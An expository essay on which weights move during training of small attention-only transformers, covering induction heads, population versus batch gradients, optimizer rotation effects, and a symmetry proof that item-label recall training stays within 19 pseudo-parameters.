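# Which Parameters Receive Gradient Updates in Small Attention-Only Transformers

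## The model, the gradient and what it means for a weight to move

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices. A small research model has thousands of weights, and a commercial one has billions. Training begins with weights that hold no information about the task and changes them in many small steps, most of which slightly lower the average prediction error.

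On some simple tasks, those steps change many weights together in a few fixed patterns, so a few numbers can describe the whole course of training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the weights of a small transformer that recalls labels from its input stay in a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training, however large the matrices are. To interpret such a result correctly, we need to be careful about what counts as a direction, which requires looking at what the model computes.

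### A transformer made of attention layers

An ordinary transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the sequence to another, and feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position by itself. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) mostly left out the MLPs and studied models with at most two attention layers. They called this a very dramatic simplification, since MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and said they did it partly because they had made little progress in understanding MLPs. Theorists still use the attention-only transformer because it is about the smallest model that does something interesting with its context.

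The model stores one vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and one for each position in the sequence. It starts by looking up the embedding of the token at position i and the vector for that position, and adding them. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream xᵢ, the vector at position i to which every layer adds its output.

An attention head works on these vectors with four matrices, Q (query), K (key), V (value) and O (output). For position i, and for every position j up to and including i, it computes a score:

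(Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ QᵀK xⱼ

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Five scores of zero give five attention weights of 20%. If one score rises to 5, its weight becomes 97.4% and the others fall to about 0.7% each. The head averages the vectors V xⱼ with these weights, multiplies the average by O and adds the result to xᵢ. A second layer does the same with the updated vectors. An output layer then multiplies the vector at the last position by another matrix to get one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns these numbers into probabilities.

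Q and K affect the result only through the product QᵀK, and V and O only through the product OV. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a head with two matrices instead of four. The merged key-query matrix QᵀK alone determines the attention scores, which set the positions a head draws on. The output-value map OV determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a position. This merged form is natural for analysis, but nobody runs a large model in it because it would be very inefficient. A head often has only 64 dimensions, while the residual stream can have thousands, so the two narrow factors are far smaller than their product.

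Two such layers are enough for a mechanism called an induction head. Suppose the input is D A B C A. B followed A earlier, so B is a sensible guess for what comes next. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of the token there, so the position of B also holds a copy of A. In the second layer, the head uses the final A as the query and compares it with the stored copies. Only the position of B holds a copy of A, so it gets the high score, and the head copies B to the end of the sequence, where the output layer turns it into a prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and stress that it holds whatever A and B are. One layer cannot do this, because without the first copying step the position of B holds no information about the token before it.

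Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only model on label recall, with 32 tokens and 32 positions, and could see the mechanism in its weights. They re-expressed the two key-query products and the output matrix in coordinates from the embeddings. Apart from some noise, each matrix then showed little more than one bright line inside a single block, either on the diagonal or just below it. In the first layer, the line below the diagonal makes each position attend to the previous one.

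Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of large language models' in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change to the weights. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task. Some function-vector heads start out as induction heads earlier in training. The case for induction heads is much stronger in small attention-only models, where the mathematics applies.

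### Gradients, for one example and for all of them

Most of the difficulties appear in a model far smaller than any transformer. The model multiplies an input x of three numbers by a 3-by-3 matrix W, and its task is to return x unchanged. The loss on one example is the squared error |x − Wx|², and the best W is the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent moves all weights at once a short way against the gradient,

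w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old),

where η is the learning rate. If W starts at zero, the gradient for a single example x is −2xxᵀ, where the entry in row i and column j of xxᵀ is the product of the i-th and j-th numbers in x. For x = (1, 2, 0) four of the nine weights get a push, two of them off the diagonal.

Suppose the three numbers in x are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Over the whole data distribution, their squares average to one and their mixed products average to zero, so the average gradient is −2(I − W), which equals −2I at the start, when W is zero. This average is called the population gradient. Its off-diagonal entries are exactly zero at every step, so the off-diagonal weights stay at zero. In a finite batch, the mixed products don't cancel exactly. With 1,000 normally distributed examples, the off-diagonal slopes at the start are about 3% as large as the diagonal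 ones, with random signs. Theorems about exact confinement therefore apply to the population gradient, and hold only up to noise in an actual training run.

Gradient flow is a second idealization. It shrinks the steps towards zero and replaces gradient descent with a differential equation, here dW/dt = 2(I − W), whose solution is W(t) = (1 − e^(−2t)) I. Actual gradient descent gives W = (1 − (1 − 2η)ⁿ) I after n steps. The two agree closely for small η, but once η exceeds 1, gradient descent overshoots further with every step and diverges, while the flow still converges. Real networks also reach this limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the steepest curvature of the loss typically rises during training until it hovers around 2/η, the value at which gradient descent starts to oscillate. Most of the difference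 between gradient descent and gradient flow arises in that regime.

In the nine-weight model, W stays a multiple of the identity even while it diverges. Weights that start in a subspace stay there even when the steps are large, as long as the gradient at every point of the subspace also lies in it. Formulas for how long learning takes depend much more on the steps being small.

### Entries and directions

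Three entries of W have a non-zero gradient, and they always change by the same amount. W is always αI for some number α, so it moves along only one direction. The number of moving parameters is three if we count entries and one if we count directions.

A weight direction is a fixed pattern of change across many weights, such as "all diagonal entries grow equally". A pseudo-parameter, here α, is the coefficient that measures how far the weights have moved along that direction. A 3-by-3 matrix has nine independent directions, and eight of them can be chosen at right angles to the identity. One of the eight is "the first diagonal entry grows and the second shrinks by the same amount". The gradient along this direction is zero, even though both entries have non-zero gradients.

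The gap between the two counts can be much wider. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) analyses a block of attention weights with one row and one column for each of S tokens, and uses the symmetry of the data to show that the block's gradient is always a multiple of I − (1/S)11ᵀ, where 11ᵀ is the matrix of all ones. With S = 10, each diagonal entry of the gradient is 0.9 times a common factor, and every other entry is −0.1 times the same factor. All 100 entries are non-zero, but the block moves along only one direction. Counting the non-zero entries would wrongly suggest that all 100 weights can change independently.

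The number of entries that move also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes of weight space so that one of them points along the identity, the three moving entries of the small model become one moving coordinate. The axes in a transformer are already partly arbitrary because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the residual stream along with every matrix that acts on it does not change the model's behaviour. The number of directions that a given path spans does not depend on the axes, so theorists count directions instead.

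Rescaling needs more care than rotation because it can change how fast parameters train. If α is the only trainable parameter, its slope is the sum of three equal slopes, so gradient flow gives dα/dt = 6(1 − α) instead of the 2(1 − α) obtained with the full matrix. α follows the same path three times as fast. Which of several pseudo-parameters grows first can therefore depend on how they are scaled.

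All this also assumes plain gradient descent. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) contains a short proof that rotating the parameter space rotates the path of stochastic gradient descent with it. Adam, the optimizer that most people use for transformers, lacks this property because it divides each weight's step by an estimate of that weight's own gradient size. Its first step moves every weight by nearly the full learning rate and keeps only the sign of the slope. In the ten-token block, the diagonal therefore moves by about +1 and all other entries by about −1, in units of the learning rate. The gradient had a ratio of nine to one, so Adam's step points in a different direction. The distortion is worse for weights whose population gradient is zero, because a 3% slope from batch noise produces a full-sized first step.

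The effect also occurs in attention heads. Multiplying Q and K by the same rotation does not change QᵀK, so two models that differ only in this way compute the same thing. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained such models and found that they stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, with key-query products that were 56% apart by the end of training.

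### The dimension of a path and the rank of a matrix

People often confuse "low-dimensional" with "low-rank". The rank of a matrix at a given moment in training is the number of independent rows it has. The dimension of a training path is the number of independent directions needed to describe every displacement of the weights from their starting point throughout training.

The rank of a weight matrix or of its updates does not determine how many dimensions its training path spans. If a 100-by-100 matrix follows W(t) = tI, it has full rank for every t > 0, but its path is a straight line. If training instead raises the 10,000 entries one at a time, each update has rank one, but the path spans 10,000 dimensions. Both cases occur in the nine-weight model. Trained on the population gradient, it follows a straight line through full-rank matrices. Trained on one example at a time, it makes only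 rank-one updates, because xxᵀ has rank one, but those updates keep changing direction.

Much of the literature on gradient descent concerns rank. When a model represents a matrix as a product of two factors and both start near zero, gradient descent tends to find a low-rank solution, and Singh shows that Adam loses this tendency. One of the test problems asks for a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3. Such matrices have 231 degrees of freedom and do not form a subspace, so a bias towards them does not determine whether the training path is a line or spans hundreds of dimensions. The identity patterns in the theory of induction heads, by contrast, have full rank.

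### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that only a few directions move may mean that the population gradient is exactly zero in all other directions. This is usually proved from a symmetry of the data, like the one that made the mixed products above average to zero. If it holds at every point of a subspace, that subspace is invariant, meaning that training that starts inside it never leaves. Training that starts outside an invariant subspace need not move toward it, though in the nine-weight model it does, because the off-diagonal weights shrink like e^(−2t). For transformers on a broad class of recall tasks, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves only that its subspace is invariant, and reports experiments in which training that starts outside also moves toward it.

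A weaker claim is that the gradient in the other directions is small. In their experiments, Nichani and colleagues saw all but three blocks of the weights "remain small", which doesn't imply that they were exactly zero. The difference matters because a small gradient can grow. A weight that obeys dw/dt = w stays at zero if it starts there, but grows from 0.001 to 1 in about seven units of time.

Another claim is that a training path looks low-dimensional when measured. The standard tool is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which snapshots from training vary most. Olsson and colleagues applied it to their models' losses on 10,000 tokens, which reflect behaviour rather than weights. They plotted the first two components and warned that the models also move in directions the plot leaves out. This kind of analysis measures the share of the variation that lies along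 the chosen directions. It cannot show that the remainder is zero or that the model could do without it, and 50 snapshots can reveal at most 49 dimensions, however the model moves between them.

The last claim is that a few directions are enough to learn the task. Constrained training tests this: the experimenter projects the weights back onto the chosen subspace after every step and checks whether the model still learns the task. Success does not show that unconstrained training keeps to those directions. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, that predicts (a + b)x can learn any slope by changing a while b is held at zero. If both weights start at zero and are free to change, gradient descent moves them equally, which is a direction the constraint excludes.

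### What reduced models leave out, and why

Theorists need a model they can differentiate by hand to get exact results, so they do much more than drop the MLPs. Most train the merged key-query matrix QᵀK directly. Musat and colleagues explain that when Q and K are separate, they can be rotated together, a freedom Singh exploited, which changes the weights without changing any attention score. Merging them removes this freedom, but it also changes the training dynamics, because gradient steps in Q and K do not combine into a gradient step in QᵀK.

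The weights usually start at zero, which Muşat and colleagues defend as a reasonable approximation to small random weights. Zero also lies in every subspace, so the weights start inside whichever one the theorem is about. Zero initialization works only if Q and K are merged into a single matrix. If they are separate and both start at zero, the gradient for Q is proportional to K and the gradient for K to Q, so neither ever moves, and the head attends equally to everything throughout training.

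Another common change is the disentangled residual stream, which goes back to *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023). In an ordinary transformer the layers add their outputs together, which makes it hard to tell where each part of the sum came from. In the disentangled version each layer appends its output as new coordinates, so every block of a weight matrix has a plain meaning, such as "compare the current token with the token that the first layer retrieved". This makes the vector wider. With one head per layer it doubles at every layer, so the model of Nichani and colleagues, for 10 tokens and 20 positions, goes from 30 coordinates to 60 to 120. The design is still used, for instance in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026).

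Output-value maps are treated similarly. Nichani and colleagues absorb the value matrices into the output layer. Musat and colleagues fix each map in advance so that every head writes into a separate subspace. They call this the main simplification of their analysis and only sketch how it might be removed. Both choices imitate a very wide network, in which random projections barely overlap.

Nichani and colleagues go further by freezing parameters. After seeing that most blocks stayed small in their experiments, they set those blocks to zero, fixed the output layer, and proved their theorem for the two remaining blocks, which they trained one after the other. The other directions do not move in this reduced model because they are held fixed. The same paper proves that disentangled and ordinary attention-only transformers can compute the same functions, but this does not imply that gradient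 descent follows the same path in both.

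## Item-label recall: a proof that at most 19 directions move

The theorem of Muşat and colleagues concerns a recall task in which the model reads a list of N items, each followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and must return that item's label. An induction head performs this task. The proof that training stays within 19 dimensions is short and consists mostly of rotating the data and checking what changes.

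### The task and the model

Each item and each label is a vector of D random numbers. In the experiments, each number comes from a standard normal distribution, and every sequence gets new vectors. The model therefore can't reuse associations from earlier sequences and has to read the label from the prompt. If it always answers with the zero vector, its average squared error is D.

Each item aᵢ comes with a random position vector pᵢ, also of length D. Its label bᵢ comes with the same position vector after the two halves have traded places, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (3, 4, 1, 2). M is the matrix that makes this swap. Swapping twice restores the original, so MM = I. The query is a copy of one item, a_q, with zeros in place of a position vector. With two pairs and a question about the first item, the input is

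```
[ a₁ | p₁  ]
[ b₁ | p₁M ]
[ a₂ | p₂  ]
[ b₂ | p₂M ]
[ a₁ | 0   ]
```

and the correct answer is b₁. The position vectors change with every sequence, but the relation between an item's vector and its label's vector is always M, and an attention head can learn that relation.

The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output layer. It uses merged key-query matrices and a disentangled residual stream. The heads have no value or output matrices, so each head retrieves a weighted average of what it attends to. Each position starts with 2D numbers, made up of a token part (the item or label) and a position vector. The first layer compares positions using a 2D-by-2D matrix W⁽¹⁾ and appends what it retrieves. Each position then holds 4D numbers: its own token, its own position vector, a retrieved token and a retrieved position vector. The second layer does the same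 with a 4D-by-4D matrix W⁽²⁾, which leaves 8D numbers at each position. An 8D-by-D matrix W⁽³⁾ maps the query's 8D numbers to the prediction z. The loss is |b_q − z|² and ignores the outputs at all other positions.

That makes 4D² + 16D² + 8D² = 28D² weights, or 7,168 when D is 16. They form 28 D by D blocks, each connecting one part of the residual stream with another part or with the output.

### The 19 numbers

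The theorem has three assumptions. All weights start at zero. Training follows the population gradient. The data are isotropic, which means that a sequence stays equally likely if one orthogonal matrix rotates all its items and labels, or if one rotates all its position vectors. The weights then have this form at every step:

```
W⁽¹⁾ =  [ α₁I      0       ]
        [ 0     α₂I + α₃M  ]

W⁽²⁾ =  [ β₁I      0          β₂I      0          ]
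        [ 0     β₃I + β₄M     0     β₅I + β₆M     ]
        [ β₇I      0          β₈I      0          ]
        [ 0     β₉I + β₁₀M    0     β₁₁I + β₁₂M   ]

W⁽³⁾ =  [ γ₁I   0   γ₂I   0   γ₃I   0   γ₄I   0 ]ᵀ
```

There are 3 + 12 + 4 = 19 pseudo-parameters. With D = 1,000, the model would have 28 million weights, and the same 19 numbers would describe them.

In the first layer, α₁ sets how strongly a position attends to tokens like its own, α₂ sets how strongly it attends to position vectors like its own, and α₃ sets how strongly it attends to position vectors that are the swap of its own. For a label and its own item, the α₃ term of the score is α₃(pᵢM)Mpᵢᵀ = α₃|pᵢ|², which averages α₃D. The term averages zero for every other pair, so a positive α₃ makes each label attend to its item.

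The second layer has more to compare, because the attending position and the position it attends to can each use either their own token or the one they retrieved. This gives four combinations. Position vectors give four more, each with a plain and a swapped version, for a total of twelve. One of these, β₂, compares the query's own token with the token that each position retrieved in the first layer. The output layer adds up four token parts, and γ₃ is the weight of the token that the second head retrieves directly. Together, α₃, β₂ and γ₃ make an induction head.

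### Why the gradient keeps this form

Suppose we multiply every item and label by an orthogonal matrix E, which is a combination of rotations and reflections, and every position vector by another orthogonal matrix F. A label's position vector pᵢM should then become pᵢMF, but applying the swap M to the new vector pᵢF gives pᵢFM. The two agree if FM = MF. This holds when F applies the same rotation to both halves of the vector, whether or not it also swaps them. The proof uses only matrices F of this kind.

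Now suppose the weights already have the 19-number form. Let X₁ hold the token parts of all positions and X₂ their position vectors. The first-layer scores are

α₁X₁X₁ᵀ + α₂X₂X₂ᵀ + α₃X₂MX₂ᵀ.

The rotation replaces X₁ with X₁E and X₂ with X₂F. The first term becomes α₁X₁EEᵀX₁ᵀ, which equals the old term because EEᵀ = I. The second term is unchanged because FFᵀ = I. In the third term, F commutes with M, so FMFᵀ = MFFᵀ = M. The scores therefore stay the same, and so do the attention weights. The head averages the same positions in the same proportions, so it retrieves the same content as before, with E applied to the token part and F to the position vector.

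The second layer has twelve terms instead of three, and the same cancellations remove E and F from each. The prediction z is a weighted sum of four token parts, so it becomes zE, and the correct answer b_q becomes b_qE. Rotations preserve lengths, so the loss |b_q − z|² does not change.

The gradient does change. Consider the output block that reads a part v of the query's residual stream. For one sequence its gradient is G = 2vᵀ(z − b_q). If v is a token part, the rotated sequence gives 2(vE)ᵀ(z − b_q)E = EᵀGE. If v is a position vector, it gives FᵀGE. For an attention block, the gradient is a sum over pairs of positions k and l,

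G = Σ sₖₗ uₖᵀu′ₗ,

where uₖ and u′ₗ are the two parts that the block compares and sₖₗ is the slope of the loss with respect to that pair's score. The rotation changes neither the scores nor the way the loss depends on them, so the slopes stay the same. G again picks up one rotation on each side.

A rotated sequence is exactly as likely as the original, so averaging the gradient over rotated sequences gives the same result as averaging over the originals. For a block that connects token parts, the average gradient must therefore satisfy G = EᵀGE for every orthogonal E. If E reverses the sign of the first coordinate, every entry of G that connects that coordinate with another changes sign. Since G must also stay the same, those entries are zero. Repeating this for the other coordinates leaves only the diagonal. If E instead exchanges two coordinates, it exchanges the two corresponding diagonal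 entries, so all diagonal entries must be equal and G is a multiple of I.

The average gradient is less constrained for a block that compares position vectors, because F has to treat both halves alike. Each of the block's four quarters is a multiple of the identity, by the argument about signs and exchanges. An F that swaps the halves exchanges diagonally opposite quarters, so the average gradient is cI + dM for some numbers c and d. For a block that connects a token part with a position vector, reversing the sign of every position vector while leaving the tokens unchanged turns G into −G, so the average is zero.

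| The block connects | Rotation turns G into | Average gradient | Blocks | Pseudo-parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two token parts | EᵀGE | cI | 9 | 9 |
| two position vectors | FᵀGF | cI + dM | 5 | 10 |
| a token part and a position vector | EᵀGF or FᵀGE | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The rest of the proof is by induction. Zero weights have the 19-number form, with all 19 numbers equal to zero. If the weights have the form at one step, the average gradient has it too. The next weights are the old ones minus a multiple of that gradient, so they also have the form, whatever the learning rate.

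The argument is an instance of a general principle. When the data have a symmetry that the network's layers can respect, the weights that respect it form an invariant subspace of gradient flow and of full gradient descent. Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023) proved this for a broad class of networks, including ones with attention layers, in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*. Musat and colleagues later used the same kind of argument for the larger class of block-list tasks.

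### What each assumption does

Isotropy removes most of the weights from the problem, but the proof only needs the data to be symmetric under reversing signs, exchanging coordinates and swapping the halves of the position vectors. The same 19 directions would still suffice if every entry of every vector were independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Such data would not be isotropic, since rotating a vector would usually produce entries other than ±1.

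The result already fails at the first step when the coordinates differ from one another. When items and labels are independent and average zero, the first gradient for the γ₃ block is −2/(2N+1) times the covariance matrix of the labels. If some coordinates vary more than others, the diagonal entries grow at different rates, and describing the block takes D numbers instead of one. If the coordinates are correlated, off-diagonal entries also grow. Words from a fixed vocabulary add another complication, because exchanging two words can leave the data unchanged while reversing the sign of an embedding does not. Musat and colleagues point out that a multiple of the all-ones matrix then remains in the gradient unless the embeddings average to zero.

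As in the nine-weight model, the unwanted slopes cancel completely only in the population gradient. With N = 4 and a batch of 512 sequences, the off-diagonal slopes in the γ₃ block are typically about 15% as large as the diagonal ones at the first step. The γ₁ block should have no gradient at that point, but its entries get random slopes about 40% as large as γ₃'s slope. With N = 16, these random slopes are almost 1.5 times γ₃'s slope, because the useful signal shrinks as the list grows.

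Later batches bring new errors with new signs, while the slope of γ₃ keeps its sign for some time. The errors also disturb the 19 numbers less than one might expect from their size. Nordenfors and colleagues show for gradient flow that a small displacement outside the symmetric subspace affects the motion inside it only in proportion to its square. They leave stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch at each step, to future work and note that it can jump away from the subspace.

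The proof also works from any nonzero starting point that has the 19-number form. Small random weights do not have that form, and training that starts outside an invariant subspace need not move toward it.

The two-weight loss L = (uv + 1)² shows how a slight perturbation can make training leave an invariant line. Exchanging u and v does not change L, so training that starts on the line u = v stays on it and moves to u = v = 0, where the loss is 1. But if u and v differ at all, the difference grows, and training ends at a point where uv = −1 and the loss is zero.

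Nordenfors and colleagues prove that neural networks can behave this way too, with a point that is a stable minimum for training inside the symmetric subspace but unstable for unconstrained training on the same symmetric data. One remedy is to penalize the part of the weights outside the subspace. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) prove that a strong enough penalty makes the subspace attracting, under some conditions on the loss. They also trained small image classifiers on randomly rotated handwritten digits, starting close to the symmetric weights. The classifiers stayed close with a penalty coefficient of 1 but drifted away with 0.0001. The theorem on label recall includes no such penalty.

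In the recall model, if the attention matrices have the 19-number form and stay fixed, the loss is a convex quadratic function of W⁽³⁾, so gradient flow never takes W⁽³⁾ further from its own structured form. This guarantee does not extend to the attention matrices. At zero weights the loss does not depend on them, because W⁽³⁾ is zero and passes nothing on. The loss is therefore flat along every attention weight, and if one of these weights has a non-zero cross term with another weight, the loss must curve downward along some direction that combines the two.

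Such cross terms exist outside the 19 dimensions, for example between an off-diagonal weight in the β₂ block and the corresponding weight in the γ₃ block. With N = 4 and normally distributed data, the downward curvature in the plane of these two weights is about −0.0014, compared with an upward curvature of 0.27 along the output weight alone. The downward curvature is weak and changes as soon as the weights leave zero, but it means that the subspace is not attracting in every direction at the point where training starts.

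The choice of optimizer matters less here than in the ten-token block, where Adam's first step pointed in a different direction from the gradient. All the weights in each of the 19 patterns have the same gradient, and no weight belongs to two patterns. With the exact population gradient, Adam would therefore move all weights in a pattern equally and leave weights outside the patterns at zero, so it would stay in the subspace too. The noise of finite batches would push it out.

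### How many of the 19 can move

Muşat and colleagues write in their introduction that only 19 dimensions have non-zero gradients. Their theorem proves the slightly weaker claim that the training path stays within a 19-dimensional subspace. Symmetry rules out every direction outside that subspace, but it cannot show that all 19 remaining directions have non-zero gradients. The model's equations rule out four of them.

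The loss depends only on the output at the query, so W⁽²⁾ affects it only through the query's attention scores. The score for position l is uW⁽²⁾uₗᵀ, where u holds the query's 4D numbers after the first layer. The second D numbers are the query's own position vector, which is zero. These zeros multiply the second row of blocks in W⁽²⁾, which contains β₃, β₄, β₅ and β₆, so these four parameters don't affect the prediction. Their gradient is zero and they stay at zero, so at most 15 directions can move.

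This zero is more robust than the ones that follow from symmetry because it holds for every sequence, so batch noise cannot disturb it. The output block that reads the query's missing position vector has no gradient for the same reason. Counting the four blocks in the second row of W⁽²⁾, five blocks have weights that never move, which is 1,280 of the 7,168 weights when D is 16. β₃ to β₆ could move if the query had a position vector or if the loss also counted predictions at other positions.

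At the first step, all weights are zero, so the prediction is zero. The signal to the attention layers, 2(z − b_q)W⁽³⁾ᵀ, is also zero because W⁽³⁾ is zero. So neither attention matrix moves, and only the four output coefficients can change. The average gradient of an output block is the average of −2vᵀb_q, where v is the part of the query's residual stream that the block reads.

For γ₁, v is the query item a_q. If items and labels are independent, the average of a_qᵀb_q is zero and γ₁ does not move. For γ₂ and γ₃, v is the plain average of all 2N + 1 tokens in the input, because both heads still attend to every token equally. The correct label contributes 1/(2N+1) of that average, so both coefficients have a slope of −2/(2N+1), or −0.22 with four pairs. For γ₄, v is an average of averages, because the second head averages the first head's outputs across positions. The first head cannot attend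 to later positions, so its outputs at positions before the correct label do not include that label. With four pairs, each equally likely to be queried, the slope for γ₄ is −0.20.

So γ₂, γ₃ and γ₄ move on the first step, and γ₂ and γ₃ move by the same amount. This requires the separate assumption that items and labels are independent, because isotropy does not imply it. The definition of isotropy rotates items and labels together, so the data could be isotropic even if every label were a noisy copy of its item. In that case γ₁ would move on the first step.

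On the second step, γ₁ has a gradient even with independent labels. The prediction now contains some of a_q, which appears in the averages twice, as an item and as the query, and a negative γ₁ subtracts part of it. The attention matrices can also start to move, because W⁽³⁾ is no longer zero. The position vector that the query retrieves is the average of all pᵢ, all pᵢM and the query's own zeros, so swapping its halves does not change it. I and M therefore have the same effect in the blocks that read this vector for the query, which gives β₉ and β₁₀ equal slopes, and likewise β₁₁ and β₁₂. These pairs can separate only after α₁ changes, because only α₁ can make the query's first-layer attention uneven.

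### The weights after training

To see whether the structure survives batch noise, Muşat and colleagues trained the disentangled model with SGD, with D = 16, a learning rate of 1 and 512 sequences per batch. They plotted all three matrices at three moments in each run:

| Item-label pairs | Steps at which they plotted the weights |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100, 200, 400 |
| 8 | 200, 400, 800 |
| 16 | 250, 500, 1,000 |

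The matrices have the form the theorem predicts, and α₃, β₂ and γ₃ are clearly larger than the other coefficients. The theorem does not require the item and label vectors to be at right angles to each other. The runs with 16 pairs test this, since 32 vectors cannot all be at right angles in 16 dimensions, and the structure appears there too.

These plots show visually that the patterns dominate the noise, which the theorem alone does not guarantee for finite batches. They don't measure how much of the weights lies outside the 19 dimensions.

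The ordinary transformer that the same researchers trained on label recall is a harder test because it violates almost every assumption of the theorem. It has separate query, key, value and output matrices, starts from random weights and learns from finite batches. Its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of 32, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label. The residual stream and the heads are 2,048 numbers wide, so the model has about 34 million weights. The researchers trained it for 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights toward zero. Each step used 512 new sequences of eight pairs and a query, and each sequence started at a random place among the 32 positions.

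The coordinates that make the ordinary model's weights readable come from the 64 token and position embeddings and the copies of them that the two heads write into the residual stream. In these coordinates, the weights become a 64-by-64 matrix for the first layer, a 128-by-128 matrix for the second and a 32-by-256 matrix for the output, with 28,672 entries in total, or 28D² for D = 32. These entries determine every attention score and every output, so the ordinary model reduces to matrices of the same shape as the disentangled model's.

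Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this model is close to the very wide network that a disentangled residual stream imitates.

The bright lines in these matrices correspond to α₃, β₂ and γ₃, and the researchers attribute the noise around them partly to random initialization and SGD. In the first layer, the line below the diagonal takes the place of the swap M. Because sequences start at random places, shifting the positions leaves the data roughly unchanged. This symmetry would allow a separate attention strength for every distance between two positions, so it does not explain why there is only one line. Training mainly strengthened attention at a distance of one, which is the distance an induction head uses.

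## Three directions inside the 19: which moves first, and how long it takes

At most 15 of the 19 coefficients can change during training, and the three that form an induction head end up much larger than the rest. α₃ links each label to its item, β₂ matches the query with the stored copies of the items, and γ₃ passes the retrieved label on to the prediction. Muşat and colleagues tracked all 19 and found that the loss fell as these three grew.

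The other coefficients could still matter during training. For example, γ₂ has the same slope as γ₃ at the first step, so it has to move too. Muşat and colleagues therefore retrained the model with only the three coefficients free to change, then analysed that three-coefficient system to find out how long an induction head takes to form.

### Training with 16 coefficients held at zero

The test used 16 item-label pairs, D = 32, a learning rate of 1 and batches of 256 sequences. They constrained the weights to the three-dimensional subspace of α₃, β₂ and γ₃ and compared the result with an ordinary run. With the constraint, the induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly sooner. They plotted the same comparison for 8 pairs and for a more crowded case, with 32 pairs in 16 dimensions.

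The head start likely occurs because γ₂ and γ₃ have the same effect early in training. While both heads attend to everything equally, they retrieve the same average, so the prediction depends on the sum of the two coefficients. In ordinary training, γ₂ supplies part of that sum, so γ₃ stays smaller and passes a weaker signal back to the second attention layer. When γ₂ is held at zero, γ₃ grows faster, which strengthens that signal.

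The experiment shows that three directions are enough to learn the task, although ordinary training also uses at least one other, γ₂. Any help from the other directions is small enough for a theory to leave them out.

### The loss as a function of three numbers

From here on, α, β and γ stand for α₃, β₂ and γ₃. To get a formula for the loss, Muşat and colleagues add three assumptions about the task and the model. First, all items and labels have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same holds for the position vectors and their swapped copies. Second, the query always refers to the last pair. Third, no position can attend to itself, which is not standard but makes the proofs much simpler.

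The last label can then attend to 2N − 1 earlier positions. Its own item gets a score of α and the others get zero, so the share of attention that goes to the item is

g = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2).

This is also how much of the item the label's position holds after the first layer. No other position that the query can see holds any of it. In the second layer, the correct label therefore gets a score of βg, and the other 2N − 1 positions get zero. If we write s for e^(βg) and r for s + 2N − 1, the query gives a share s/r of its attention to the correct label and 1/r to each of the others. The prediction is γ times the resulting average. Since all the vectors in it are at right angles, its squared error is

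```
L = γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/r² − 2γs/r + 1
```

Every sequence gives the same loss, whatever its vectors are. Gradient flow on the three coefficients follows from differentiating the formula:

```
dγ/dt = 2s/r − 2γ(s² + 2N − 1)/r²
dβ/dt = 2(2N − 1) g s γ [1/r² − γ(s − 1)/r³]
dα/dt = β(1 − g) dβ/dt
```

All three coefficients start at zero. The second equation contains a factor γ, so β has no gradient, and the third contains a factor β, so α has none either. Only γ moves, at a rate of 1/N, because the average over the list contains a little of the correct label.

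Once γ is positive, the loss depends on where the query attends, so β gets a gradient. The signal is weak because the correct label's position holds only a fraction 1/(2N − 1) of its item. Once β is also positive, the loss depends on how much of the item that position holds, so α gets a gradient. With N = 8, the equations give γ ≈ 0.12, β ≈ 0.0005 and α ≈ 10⁻⁷ after one unit of time.

### Order N and order N²

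Muşat and colleagues count a coefficient as having emerged when it first reaches 1/2, and the induction head as having emerged when all three coefficients have. They prove that γ emerges first, then β, then α. γ takes time of order N, meaning that for large N the time lies between two fixed multiples of N. β, α and the induction head as a whole each take time of order N².

The proof bounds the rates in three stages. In the first, γ grows to 1/2 at a rate between about 1/(2N) and 1/N, so the stage takes time of order N. α and β grow at a rate of at most order 1/N², so they are still tiny when the stage ends. In the second, γ stays below 3/2 and β grows at a rate of order 1/N², so β takes time of order N² to reach 1/2. α cannot reach 1/2 before β does, because until then the factor β(1 − g) in its equation is below 1/2.

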